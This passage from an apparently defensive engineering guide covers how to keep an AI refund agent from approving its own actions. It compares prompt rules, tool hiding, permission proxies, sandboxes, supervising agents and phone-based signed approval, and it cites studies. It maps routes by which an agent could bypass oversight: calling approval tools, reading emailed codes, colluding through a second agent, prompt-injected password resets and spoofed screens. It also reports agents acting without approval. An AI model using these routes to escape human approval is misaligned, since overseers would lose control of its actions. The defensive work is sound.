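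Neither guide lists an MCP tool that approves calls, which removes the most direct route, but the reviewer still needs to check the others. If a Permit.io user has connected the agent to the mailbox that receives the code, the agent can reach the code, as it could with Circle, but it can't reach a passkey on the user's own phone. For TrueFoundry, the reviewer should check whether the agent runs under an account that also holds the approver role.

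Velatir gives the agent two MCP tools, one to request approval and one to check a request's status. The agent can't approve anything through them, but Velatir's server doesn't carry out the action either. It returns "approved" or "denied", and the agent is supposed to proceed or stop accordingly. If the refund agent also holds `issue_refund`, it can issue refunds without requesting approval. The inventory therefore needs a row for the protected action as well as one for `approve`.

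Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* places the approve function on the agent. In Cloudflare's toolkit, an agent is a software object that holds stored data, functions and the code that calls the model. A user interface can call some of those functions, including `approve` and `reject` in the sample code. The samples don't offer either one to the model as a tool, but both run inside the agent's own program, which Kodathala and colleagues count as part of the agent. The sample `approve` also takes the approver's name as an argument, and the sample button always sends "admin". A developer who copies this code should add a check on who is calling and take the name from the login.

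An inventory should also include the two gateways' indirect functions. Permit.io administrators can list trusted agents that skip approval. By default, the exemption covers everyone in the organisation who connects with a listed agent's ID, and Permit.io warns that another application can gain the exemption by copying that ID. Administrators can also extend a request's waiting time, up to an hour in total. TrueFoundry users can gain the power to approve when someone adds them to a server with the approver role. TrueFoundry's policies cover only calls that go through the gateway to the tools they name, so a direct connection to the same server bypasses them.

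Permit.io lets a person require approval whenever their agent changes or deletes something. Turning that requirement off is an indirect function, and Permit.io handles it well by requiring the same sign-in check as for approving a request. An indirect function should be at least as hard to use as the decision it can make unnecessary.

### The refund agent's inventory

The invented shop's reviewer already knows that all seven oversight functions are in the agent's tool list. Further checks turn up more:

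- Staff log in to a web console with codes that arrive in the support inbox, which the agent reads.
- The settings file, its backups and the queue's database are on the agent's host machine.
- A second agent, which writes the manager's morning summary, holds a full staff token and reads notes that the refund agent leaves on orders.
- The owner's hardware key protects the authorisation server.

The refund agent has no shell or browser. The reviewer marks a function "in reach now" if the agent could use it with its current tools or by influencing the summary agent, and "in reach through the host" if it would first have to take control of the machine.

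| Control function | Routes found | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| `list_pending` | Tool list; summary agent | In reach now |
| `approve` | Tool list; summary agent; queue database | In reach now |
| `deny` | Tool list; summary agent; queue database | In reach now |
| `set_limit` | Tool list; summary agent; settings file | In reach now |
| `mute_alert` | Tool list; summary agent; settings file | In reach now |
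| `stop` | Tool list; summary agent | In reach now; nobody has checked whether it accepts other agents' names |
| `resume` | Tool list; summary agent; restarting the process on the host | In reach now |
| Exempt a type of refund from the queue | Settings file | In reach through the host |
| Extend the time a request may wait | Settings file | In reach through the host |
| Change who receives alerts | Settings file | In reach through the host |
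| Restore old settings | Backup folder | In reach through the host |
| Add an approver | Staff console | The agent can read the login code but can't open the console; a browser would complete the route |
| Let the agent's client receive `refunds:approve` | Authorisation server | No route found; needs the owner's hardware key |
| Pay a refund without using the queue | The service's payment credential | Unknown, so in reach until someone checks where the credential is stored |

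## Separating the agent from the service that governs it

The shop's inventory showed that the refund agent could reach all seven control functions. The shop could tell the agent not to call them, hide them from it, have the shared oversight service check who is calling, move them to a separate server with its own logins, or stop offering `approve` to software. Each option leaves the agent fewer ways to approve its own refund than the one before, but is also harder to build or work with.

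### A rule in the prompt

The easiest option is to add a sentence to the refund agent's instructions telling it never to call `approve` and to wait for staff. This probably prevents some honest mistakes, because a model that has been told what "pending" means is less likely to treat item 31 as unfinished work.

The rule works only while it stays in the model's input. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to seek approval before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue reported that the agent tried to delete emails without approval after losing her instruction during context compaction, in which a host shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input.

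Models also break rules stated in their prompts. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then ruled on 150 proposed computer operations, five times each. Of these operations, 59 were forbidden ones in disguise. By majority of the five runs, Claude Opus 5 let 53 of the 59 through, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, so a single successful test of a prompt rule is little evidence that the model will keep following it.

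Those totals depend heavily on how Jing counts requests for approval. A model could answer that the operation should run, that it should not, or that someone should approve it first. The headline figures count the third answer as if the operation had run, on the reasoning that asking for approval doesn't restrain an agent that can grant its own requests. That is true of the refund agent while `approve` is in its tool list. If a person answers through a channel the agent can't use, the same count overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, including harmless ones, and a person could have denied those requests.

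The count also understates how much work prompt rules create. No model blocked more than one of the 30 harmless operations, but Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its calls on harmless operations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. In practice, someone would have to answer those requests.

Millstone and colleagues found that prompt rules changed what agents wrote more than what they did. Six rules about handling data cut the share of final answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of trials in which a forbidden change went through fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. Training a model to follow a rule has a similar limit. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model trained never to do something still does it with some probability, which varies with the input.

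### Hiding the functions

Filtering `approve` out of the agent's tool list takes little more work than adding a prompt rule and prevents more mistakes. But the hidden function still runs if the agent calls it, and filtering doesn't block other ways to get the same result.

Taking one tool away from a coding agent can do little to limit what it can bring about. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026; a different Jing) lists 599 things a coding agent might bring about, such as deleting a file outside its project, and identifies which ones each product allows in each of its modes. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a planning mode that removes the ordinary file-editing tool from the main agent. The agent can still use its command shell and delegate work to other agents that can edit files, so it can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode. The planning mode of Google's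 Gemini CLI also removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

Hiding `approve` but leaving `set_limit` visible would repeat OpenCode's mistake. Hiding all seven functions from the refund agent would also repeat it if the agent that writes the manager's morning summary kept its full staff token.

### A permission check on the shared server

A check inside the oversight service is the first of these measures that still works when the model tries to bypass it. The service reads the caller's verified token and refuses to let the refund agent use control functions. Staff keep their chat assistant, and the shop still runs one service. *Agenra* (2026), a design for checking tool calls against a policy, states the rule such a check has to apply. The agent may call the interface that runs tools but may not change the policy or issue approvals. The application itself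 has to issue approvals correctly, since the monitor can't enforce a requirement that isn't in the policy.

Many servers can't distinguish between callers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that ask a user for authorisation once and then reuse the answer for later calls, because nothing upstream reliably identifies the caller. At the shop, the service might accept the refund agent's call to `approve` at ten because a supervisor logged in at nine. Giving the supervisor and the agent separate tokens, and checking them on every call, prevents this.

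Even with good tokens, one program still serves both the agent and the staff. It holds the payment credential and the settings, and it's safe only if every function contains the check. If a developer adds an eighth function next year and forgets the check, the agent can call that function.

### A separate server with its own identities

The shop can instead split the service in two. The refund agent connects to a server that offers `issue_refund` and a way to check whether a request is pending. Staff connect to another server, which has the seven control functions, accepts only staff tokens and runs on a machine the agent can't write to. The agent's server can add a request to the queue but can't change one that is already there. OpenSSH uses the same kind of split. A flaw in the agent's server could then produce bad requests, but that server couldn't approve them.

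With two servers, the shop has to patch both, manage two sets of credentials, and keep the servers separate. If a developer connects the staff server to the agent's host to save time, or stores a staff token there, the two servers give no more protection than one.

In August 2026, Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda developed this kind of separation in detail, calling it out-of-band policy enforcement. All of the agent's calls go through a proxy that holds the credentials for the systems behind it. The platform running the agent attaches the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments that the model writes. If the model could set the identity itself, it could claim to be an agent with a looser policy.

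The proxy combines two policies. The owner of the data or payment system writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. The agent's builder can add an agent policy, which can only narrow it:

1. Every call starts out denied.
2. A matching owner rule can make the call eligible. An agent rule can't.
3. Each matching rule from either policy then gives one of three results, ordered from strictest to loosest: deny, defer, permit.
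4. The proxy applies the strictest result. Where rules set numerical caps, it applies the smallest.

Because the strictest result always applies, adding an agent rule can only tighten the outcome or leave it unchanged, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties, assuming that identities are genuine, that every call passes through the proxy and that the proxy correctly identifies what each call does.

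Suppose the shop owner's policy permits refunds up to $500 and defers larger ones to staff, while the builder, cautious about a new agent, defers everything above $200. A $300 refund waits for staff, because "defer" is stricter than "permit". If somebody later tampers with the builder's policy and changes $200 to $1,000, a $740 refund still waits because it exceeds the owner's limit. But if the owner mistakenly writes $5,000 instead of $500, the proxy will enforce the $5,000 limit.

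A deferred call is a request held until it is approved, rejected or expires. It has a named approval route and a deadline, and a decision that arrives after the deadline has no effect. The agent can't read or write to the channel that carries the decision. An approver can release the request but can't rewrite it or overturn the owner's denial. Because expired requests are denied, an inattentive approver doesn't release money by accident, but legitimate refunds will also lapse over a long weekend unless somebody is on duty or the deadline allows for it.

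### What the proxy trial measured

The trial in which the proxy cut the rate of leaks and forbidden changes from 57.6% to 0.2% covered 71 tasks under 17 combinations of model and protection, three times each, for 3,621 runs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, all well behind the models of late 2026. Millstone and colleagues counted a "trace failure" even when protected data entered the model's input but not its answer. The estimated reduction was 41.2 percentage points when each family of similar tasks was given equal weight.

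Most of those failures were about data, but the smaller number of forbidden changes is more relevant to approval queues. Forbidden changes went through in 5.5% of runs with prompt rules alone and in none with the proxy. That supports putting the check outside the model, though the baseline shows that these agents didn't often attempt forbidden changes that the mock systems would accept.

The task completion rate fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the proxy was supposed to deny or hold, and the scoring counted those as incomplete. On the five tasks that should have passed untouched, agents with the proxy succeeded 90.0% of the time, but five tasks are too few to predict how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work. A stricter measure, which counted only useful work done without a leak or a forbidden change, rose by 21.8 points in the equally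 weighted comparison (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2) and by 19.1 points when a different model did the judging.

Only two of the tasks required a request to be held. The released prototype holds the request and sends nothing onward, but it never resumes an approved request and doesn't record an expiry as final. Millstone and colleagues say Redpanda's commercial version does both, but they didn't test it in the trial. There are therefore no measured results for durable human approval, the part the refund queue most depends on, although it is carefully specified.

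### Four roles and a sandbox

Jing tested a fuller separation of roles on a Windows computer in September 2026. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An "ask" that goes unanswered for a fixed time becomes a denial. An executor with the necessary privileges checks the gate's approval before carrying out the action. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule. In the shop, the refund agent would be the planner, the gate would apply the $500 rule, and only the executor would hold the payment credential.

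Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely. Jing's implementation has 1,635 lines of code and 17 policy rules, and the gate never calls a language model. Where possible, the planner submits a structured request with a named operation and full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a line of shell commands.

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. The main measure covers the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

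| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent runs commands directly | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles, structured requests and file checks | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox limits which files the agent's programs can write to, and it stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else. The gate failed to recognise an unusual way of referring to a protected file, but the sandbox protected the file however a program referred to it. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in released products. Some commands escaped review in Codex and OpenCode because the check examined individual requests without limiting what an approved program could do next. Codex's sandbox still protected files outside the project, but OpenCode had no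 sandbox.

In the shop's case, this applies to the settings file, the backups and the queue's database, which are all on the same machine as the agent. Even a perfect check on `set_limit` won't protect the limit if another program can edit it on disk.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 with usable results (7.6%) took effect. The close match is less reassuring than it looks because the simulation had predicted none of those five successes. One of the five deleted a file that the sandbox should have protected but didn't, because it restricted deletions on only one disk volume. A separate test with the sandbox switched on and off is better evidence of its value. Of 88 attacks, 45 were refused with the sandbox on but executed with it off, and none showed the reverse.

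The full system wrongly blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox then blocked them because its list of writable folders was shorter than the gate's. A builder can prevent many of these wrongful blocks by making the two lists match.

These results also count "ask" as executed. The 7.7% includes any attack that the gate referred to an approver, so an independent person who refused some of them could only lower it. Ordinary tasks that had to wait for approval count as completed, so the results don't show how much work the approvers would have. Jing applied the same rule to the prompt-only models, where disguised attacks succeeded 89.8% to 100% of the time. That gap is large, but its size with a person in the loop is unknown, because the rule counts a model that asks before a dangerous operation the same as one that goes straight ahead. The prompt-only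 models were also tested on a smaller sample of cases than the four-role system.

### No approve function for software

The shop could go further and give software no way to approve anything. Staff would approve or reject requests on a page behind their own login, and neither server would offer `approve` as a tool.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a working version of this separation for sensitive operations. *How Multi-party approval works* describes the process. A person or program starts the operation through the normal interface, and the operation waits for approval. The approvers get an email and open a separate portal, where they see who requested what. If enough of them agree, say three out of five, the operation runs with the requester's permissions, provided the requester still has them. Requests expire after 24 hours, and AWS counts both expiry and silence as rejection.

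AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Multi-party approval* lists permissions for starting a session, cancelling one and reading its status, but none for casting a vote. Approvers also have a different kind of identity and aren't principals in the system that gives programs their permissions, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works with IAM*. An administrator therefore can't grant an agent the right to vote by giving it too many permissions.

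A reviewer still has two routes to check. The same list of permissions includes `UpdateApprovalTeam`, the kind of indirect control function that the shop's inventory covers. Administrators of the identity system could also impersonate an approver by resetting that person's login. In February 2026, AWS (2026) responded by requiring a six-digit code for every vote and sending it to the approver's registered email address. The code helps against the administrator but, like Circle's emailed code, doesn't protect against an agent that can read the approver's mailbox.

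If `approve` isn't a tool, the refund agent can't call it by mistake, and a developer can't expose it by connecting the wrong server. But staff can't clear the queue from a chat assistant, and refunds requested at night wait until morning because no supervising agent can help release them. The approval page also has to block automated use, since an agent with a browser and a staff login could press its buttons.

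### Letting a supervising agent approve

Waiting for people to approve actions is slow when there are many requests, so both OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model decide many of the requests from their coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without approval. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the working agent found a safer way. After the other three, it stopped to ask a person, so people were interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

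People also review permission prompts badly when there are too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

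Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A refund queue may also get more attention than a stream of permission prompts. Anthropic found that users accept 97% of such prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Reviewers might treat ten large refunds a day more like plans, and a thousand small ones more like prompts.

Reviewing models make errors that matter for refunds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. A supervisor reading "your manager already agreed to this" in a customer's email could make a similar error. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer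 caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but that testers could mislead it. They don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees, and they warn against relying on theirs to catch a model that is hiding its intentions.

Both products have protections around the reviewer that a supervising agent on MCP may lack. The working agent has no approve function, because the software that runs it consults the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the working agent keeps its existing sandbox and its network and file limits. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from the check, so that neither the agent nor someone who plants instructions in an email can argue for approval. A supervising agent lacks these protections if it has `approve` in its tool list and reads both the customer's email and the refund agent's reasons.

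### When agents approve one another

The main objection to supervising agents is that separation of duties assumes people can't approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other," as the company Kovrr writes in a passage that Jing quotes. MCPlexer's rule against self-approval within one session has this gap.

Anthropic describes one way this can happen without an attacker. When one agent delegates work to another, its message appears where a user's message normally would, so the request looks authorised. Anthropic's check therefore examines the task before the handover, while it's still clear that an agent chose it. At the shop, the refund agent could leave a note on an order saying the refund has been approved, and the summary agent could use its staff token to act on the note.

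Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell whether an added agent is a check. For each outcome, they find the groups of people and agents that can bring it about, leaving out anyone whose help isn't needed. The system has copied authority if the new agent can do alone what another could already do alone, and has divided it if the outcome now needs both of them.

In Codex's normal mode, the main agent can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and 279 only with the user's approval. Any agent it starts gets the same powers, so starting more agents adds no check. Gemini CLI's optional model review does divide authority. In the mode with almost no human confirmation, it raises the average number of participants required for an outcome from 1.013 to 1.993, but the agent can still bring about the same outcomes.

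A reviewer can also have too much power. Codex's automatic reviewer can cause 134 of the outcomes without the main agent. A reviewer shouldn't need tools to do the work it approves.

The refund agent can currently both request and approve the $740 refund, so the method gives a group of one. If the shop moves `approve` to a staff-only server, payment requires the agent and a member of staff. If the shop then also gives `approve` to a supervising agent, payment still requires two participants, but they can be the two agents, so no person has to take part.

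The count is limited because Chen and colleagues treat every reviewer as a separate participant, even one that is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews. Two agents that read the same injected email therefore still count as two.

### A supervisor that can refuse but not release

The shop could let the supervising agent deny a request or pass it to staff, and leave approval to people. If an injection fooled both agents, the bad refund would still wait in a queue for a person to review. In the proxy policy's terms, the supervisor could change a result from "defer" to "deny" but never to "permit".

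*ClawSentry* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to vet skill packages, the bundles of instructions and code that extend an agent. Its reviewing agent can list, read and search the files in a package but can't change or run anything. It returns a record of evidence, which a gateway combines with the findings of fixed rules. The gateway makes the decision and can block a package that the reviewing agent finds suspicious.

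We can be less sure that a supervisor will escalate when it should. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, gave two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, the choice of keeping another agent's decision, replacing it or escalating because they couldn't verify it. Across 288 reviews, neither model escalated. Mistral replaced all 48 decisions that were already correct, and Qwen kept 19 of the 48 that broke a binding rule. Larger models may do better, but the shop shouldn't depend on the supervisor choosing to escalate. Any request the supervisor doesn't deny should go to staff automatically. Claude Code already takes part of that choice away from the model by bringing in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

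Wrong denials also need a remedy, because an injected message could make the supervisor turn down honest customers. Ali tested a rule under which a reviewer's correction counted only if it cited a violation that software could confirm from the task's data. The rule protected every correct decision but also blocked some useful improvements. The shop could let a denial stand only if it cites something the service can check, such as an earlier refund on the same order, and send all other objections to staff as comments.

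This arrangement saves little staff time. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, and a supervisor without the power to approve would have left all 713 to people. If the refund queue grows too long, the owner can allow more refunds under a fixed rule, such as those up to $800 once the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. People can read and test the rule, and nothing a customer writes in an email can change its result. The summary agent needs only `list_pending` for its morning report, so the shop can replace its staff token with one that allows only that call.

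## Sending approvals through a channel the agent cannot reach

Moving approvals to a staff-only page takes `approve` away from the refund agent, but an agent that controls a staff member's computer can still click the button on that page itself. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out what a service needs before it can trust an approval in that situation. They call a setup that meets these requirements "inalienable human-in-the-loop", because the agent can't take the decision away from the person even after taking over the person's machine.

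An AI agent can gain access to the shop's approval queue if a supervisor installs a personal assistant on the laptop they use to clear the queue and lets it operate the browser. Without such an assistant, the problem may look unlikely, because the refund agent runs on its own host machine and staff work elsewhere.

### Parties and channels

The model starts with three parties. The person, H, decides whether to approve an action. The platform, P, is the computer H uses, and the agent controls all of it. The service, S, holds the action and runs exactly what it has accepted an approval for.

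A fourth party, the trusted device T, is outside the agent's control. It is usually a phone or a hardware wallet (a small device that stores keys and signs payments). A bank branch that the customer visits would also qualify.

Each channel between two parties has one of four labels, depending on what the agent can do to the messages on it.

| Label | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent insert its own? |
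|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The agent can block or delay messages on any channel, so no protocol can guarantee that an approval arrives. What a protocol can offer is two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol and the person approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding:** the service accepts an approval for an action only if the person saw a request for that action and approved it.

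The definition needs both properties because a service that rejects everything has the second but is useless. The agent may also interfere while the person registers a device, so a protocol that lets the agent register its own key isn't approval-binding.

### Why a reply through the agent's machine proves nothing

Suppose the supervisor has no trusted device, so everything between them and the service passes through the laptop. Suppose also that some approval protocol is complete. The agent can then defeat it:

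1. The agent runs a copy of the steps the supervisor would follow. The supervisor started with no secrets and has received everything through the laptop, so the copy has all the information it needs.
2. The agent requests a refund and passes the service's questions to the copy instead of the supervisor.
3. The copy answers "yes".
4. The service receives exactly the messages that a real approval would have produced, so it accepts. The supervisor has seen nothing.

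Any complete protocol of this kind therefore fails approval-binding. Longer codes or extra rounds of questions don't help, because the copy can answer those too. The result would hold even for a person who could do cryptography in their head.

The proof assumes that the person and the service share no secret at the start, so it doesn't cover a password that the supervisor chose before the agent arrived. However, the agent can copy that password the first time the supervisor types it into the laptop.

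This argument predates AI agents. In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) studied online banking and internet voting on computers that an attacker might control. They concluded that a person generally needs a trusted device to communicate securely with a server, though the device could be as simple as a printed list of one-time passwords. Their model assumed that the device could share keys with the server from the start and that the device's own channels were secure. Breckenridge and colleagues drop both assumptions because somebody has to set up the keys and an agent may be able to read a phone's screen.

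### What the trusted device has to do

Adding a device is necessary but not sufficient. Breckenridge and colleagues prove (Theorem 7) that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if two conditions hold. Here ℓ(A→B) is the label on the channel from A to B.

1. **Between person and device:** ℓ(T→H) ∈ {confidential, secure} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {authentic, secure}. Either the device can show the person something the agent can't read, or the person can tell the device something the agent can't forge.
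2. **Between device and service:** ℓ(S→T) ∈ {confidential, secure} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {authentic, secure}. Either the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge.

If the first condition fails, the agent can impersonate the person to the device, much as it did with the laptop. If the second fails, the agent can run a fake device, and the service will register the fake device's key.

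To prove that the conditions are sufficient, the researchers built protocols that work whenever both hold. For the shop, one of them would run like this on the supervisor's phone:

1. During enrolment, the phone generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the oversight service over a channel the agent can't forge.
2. When the agent requests a large refund, the service writes out the action, such as "Refund $740 on order 5512", and sends it to the phone. The message may pass through the laptop.
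3. The phone displays the text, and the supervisor confirms it with a fingerprint.
4. The phone signs that exact text and returns the signature, again through the laptop if necessary.
5. The service checks the signature against the public key and the text it wrote, then pays.

If the agent changes $740 to $40 in transit, the supervisor sees $40 and the phone signs $40, so the service rejects the signature. The formal model doesn't cover replay. In practice, the service should put a unique number in each request so that one signature can't release two identical refunds.

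In another of their protocols, the device shows the refund and a fresh code on a screen the agent can't read. To approve the refund, the supervisor types the code into the agent-controlled laptop, and the device signs only if it receives the same refund and code back. The agent therefore sees the code only after the supervisor has decided to approve, and the code works only for that refund. If the code were emailed instead, an agent that reads the inbox would get it before the supervisor had decided.

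### Keys that somebody can copy

Whether a real device meets the second condition depends mostly on its key. An attested key comes with a certificate that traces back to the manufacturer and shows that a genuine device generated the key. Without attestation, the service can't verify whether a newly registered key is on the supervisor's phone or on the agent's machine.

An extractable key is one that its owner can copy, for example by writing down a recovery phrase. Manufacturers often allow this so that someone who loses a cryptocurrency wallet can recover the money. But an owner who can copy a key can also give the copy to an agent.

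A person could give the agent their approval key, so the guarantee has a weak form and a strong form. Weak inalienable human-in-the-loop holds if the person is honest and keeps the key from the agent. Strong inalienable human-in-the-loop holds even if the person tries to delegate approval to the agent, so it needs an attested key that the owner can't extract or otherwise hand over. An attested key that the owner can extract can support only the weak form.

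Even trusted staff can have an ordinary reason to delegate approvals. A supervisor with forty refunds to clear could let an assistant handle them, and under the weak form the service would record forty human approvals. Someone could also approve a fraudulent refund and later blame the agent. The strong form rules out that excuse, though the person can still approve any refund they like.

### From chat replies to hardware wallets

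Breckenridge and colleagues classified devices by what a service can verify about them. Even if a phone has a trustworthy screen, they treat the channel as insecure when the service gets no evidence of that.

| Means of approval | Person and device | Device and service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | No trusted device | No trusted device | Neither form |
| Code sent by email or text | Fails | Fails | Neither form |
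| Code from an authenticator app | Fails | Fails | Neither form |
| Push-approval app | Holds in its strictest configuration | Fails | Neither form |
| Security key without a screen | Fails | Holds | Neither form |
| Bank card reader with keypad | Holds | Holds if the person is honest | Weak |
| iPhone with the Countersign app | Holds if iOS is intact | Holds if iOS is intact | Strong if iOS is intact |
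| Android phone with the Countersign app | Holds | Holds | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with the Countersign app | Holds | Holds | Strong |

Emailed codes also fail to protect accounts other than the Circle wallet. In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents a browser and access to the user's email. With 5 of the 10 models, prompt injection led the agent to reset the user's Amazon password at least once. Many sites let anyone who can read the user's email reset the password, so a strong login gives little protection if a reset can bypass it.

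NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) bar email as a separate channel for logging in because a password alone may open the inbox and attackers may intercept or reroute messages. An assistant's legitimate access to the inbox is another reason not to send approvals there. NIST still permits text messages, with restrictions, so a login method that follows its rules may not keep an agent that can read those messages from approving its own requests.

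Authenticator apps generate codes from a secret that the service usually displays as a QR code during setup. An agent that controls the screen during setup can copy the secret and generate valid codes from then on. The app also never shows the action being approved.

Security keys without a screen, such as a YubiKey, fail for a different reason, which is easy to miss because they are among the strongest ways to log in. The key is attested and nobody can extract its secret, but the person relies on the computer to show what they are approving. An agent that controls the computer can display a harmless request while the key signs a different one. The shop's inventory listed no route to the authorisation server because changing the server requires the owner's hardware key. If that key has no screen, this holds only while the owner uses it on a computer that no agent controls.

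Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, recommends hardware sign-in as a way to require human involvement "without building a custom approval layer". But according to its documentation, agents can use a session the person has already opened. For the shop, one touch in the morning could therefore cover every refund that day. This kind of sign-in proves that a person was present at the start, but it doesn't replace approval of each action.

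Push-approval apps such as Duo Mobile come closer. Breckenridge and colleagues assumed the safest settings, with a biometric check on every approval and no fallback to codes or phone calls. The app still failed because the service gets no evidence of where the key is, and an agent that reads the activation code on the screen could enrol a key of its own. A service willing to trust Duo to check all this could get the strong form on Android but couldn't prove that to an auditor.

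The weak form needs little technology. A bank customer, for example, types the payment details into a handheld card reader that isn't connected to the computer, then copies the resulting code to the screen. The bank needs no attestation because it wrote the key into the card. A customer can still delegate approval to the agent by leaving the card in a connected reader and telling the agent the PIN.

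### Countersign

Countersign, the researchers' prototype of the strong form, follows the enrolment and signing steps above. With Countersign in place of an emailed code, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could at most make a request appear on the user's device. The core of the service is about 1,000 lines of code, and the Android, iPhone and Ledger apps are about 150 each, not counting scaffolding. The researchers tested it on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex.

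On Android, the service first checks a certificate from Google showing that the signing key is in secure hardware and can't be used without a biometric check each time. The sensor sends its reading straight to that hardware, so software can't fake it. With each approval, the service also gets a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the phone's system is unmodified. This second check matters because the secure hardware can confirm that someone presented a fingerprint, but not what was on the screen. Countersign relies on Android to stop another app from drawing over the request.

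Android phones used to have a better solution, *Protected Confirmation*. Isolated hardware drew the prompt, so an approval remained trustworthy even if an attacker had compromised Android itself. Breckenridge and colleagues attribute the feature's deprecation to low adoption and high maintenance costs. They want it restored, along with an equivalent on iPhones.

The iPhone version has further gaps. Apple's attestation doesn't show whether someone has jailbroken the phone, that is, removed Apple's restrictions on its software. Apple also doesn't let an attested key require a biometric check, so the app has to enforce the check itself. The iPhone attestation happens only once, at enrolment, and a later compromise of the system wouldn't invalidate it. Android's repeated checks limit the period in which a compromise could go undetected to the time since the phone last started.

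The Ledger version avoids these problems because the agent can't run code on the wallet, and the wallet's secure chip controls or verifies the screen and buttons. But everyone who approves refunds has to carry a dedicated device. No app that Ledger ships provides the kind of key the protocol needs, so buying the wallets isn't enough. Ledger does promote its wallets for reviewing cryptocurrency transactions that agents propose, which applies the same idea to payments from the wallet itself.

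Countersign deliberately offers no way to recover a lost key, because a backup would make the key extractable. A supervisor who loses their phone has to enrol a new one.

### Whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues found that having a person approve an agent's action on a phone added no protection compared with having trusted software display the same request on the agent's own machine. The phone signed the request, while the approval on the agent's machine used no signature or second device.

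The phone version and the version on the agent's machine performed identically in 137 of 140 comparisons on scripted attacks, and in every comparison on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The three differences came from an "allow similar" option, not from the use of a phone. Only the phone version had this option, which let people approve later actions in advance. It cut the success rate of one attack from 20% to zero when the simulated approver read the main details, but raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless.

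None of the trials included a compromised display on the agent's machine. The agent was hostile but could never alter or operate the confirmation window, so the window was, in the researchers' words, as good as a phone "by construction". They report this equivalence as a negative result, and justify using the phone because it is separate from the agent's machine and provides a signature that an outsider can verify later.

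The finding is therefore compatible with the impossibility proof, which assumes that the agent has already taken over the whole machine, a case the trials left out. Breckenridge and colleagues didn't measure how often agents do this. Together, the two papers show that approving actions on a phone adds little protection while the agent can't reach the confirmation window, and that nothing on the machine can be trusted once the agent controls all of it.

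For low-value actions, a confirmation window on the same machine is reasonable if software other than the agent draws it and the agent can't press its buttons. Such a window doesn't work for an agent that operates the mouse and keyboard, which can click "approve" without breaking into anything.

High-value actions justify a separate device, because a single compromise could cost more than the device and the extra effort. An action's value depends on what it can affect later as well as the amount of money involved. In the shop, a $740 refund might need only a click on a staff computer that no agent can use, but `set_limit` and adding an approver should need the phone, since either can affect every later refund. Neither paper supports a particular dollar threshold. A shop has a reason to use signatures even for smaller refunds if its accountants or insurers want proof of who approved them.

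### Enrolment and changes to the service

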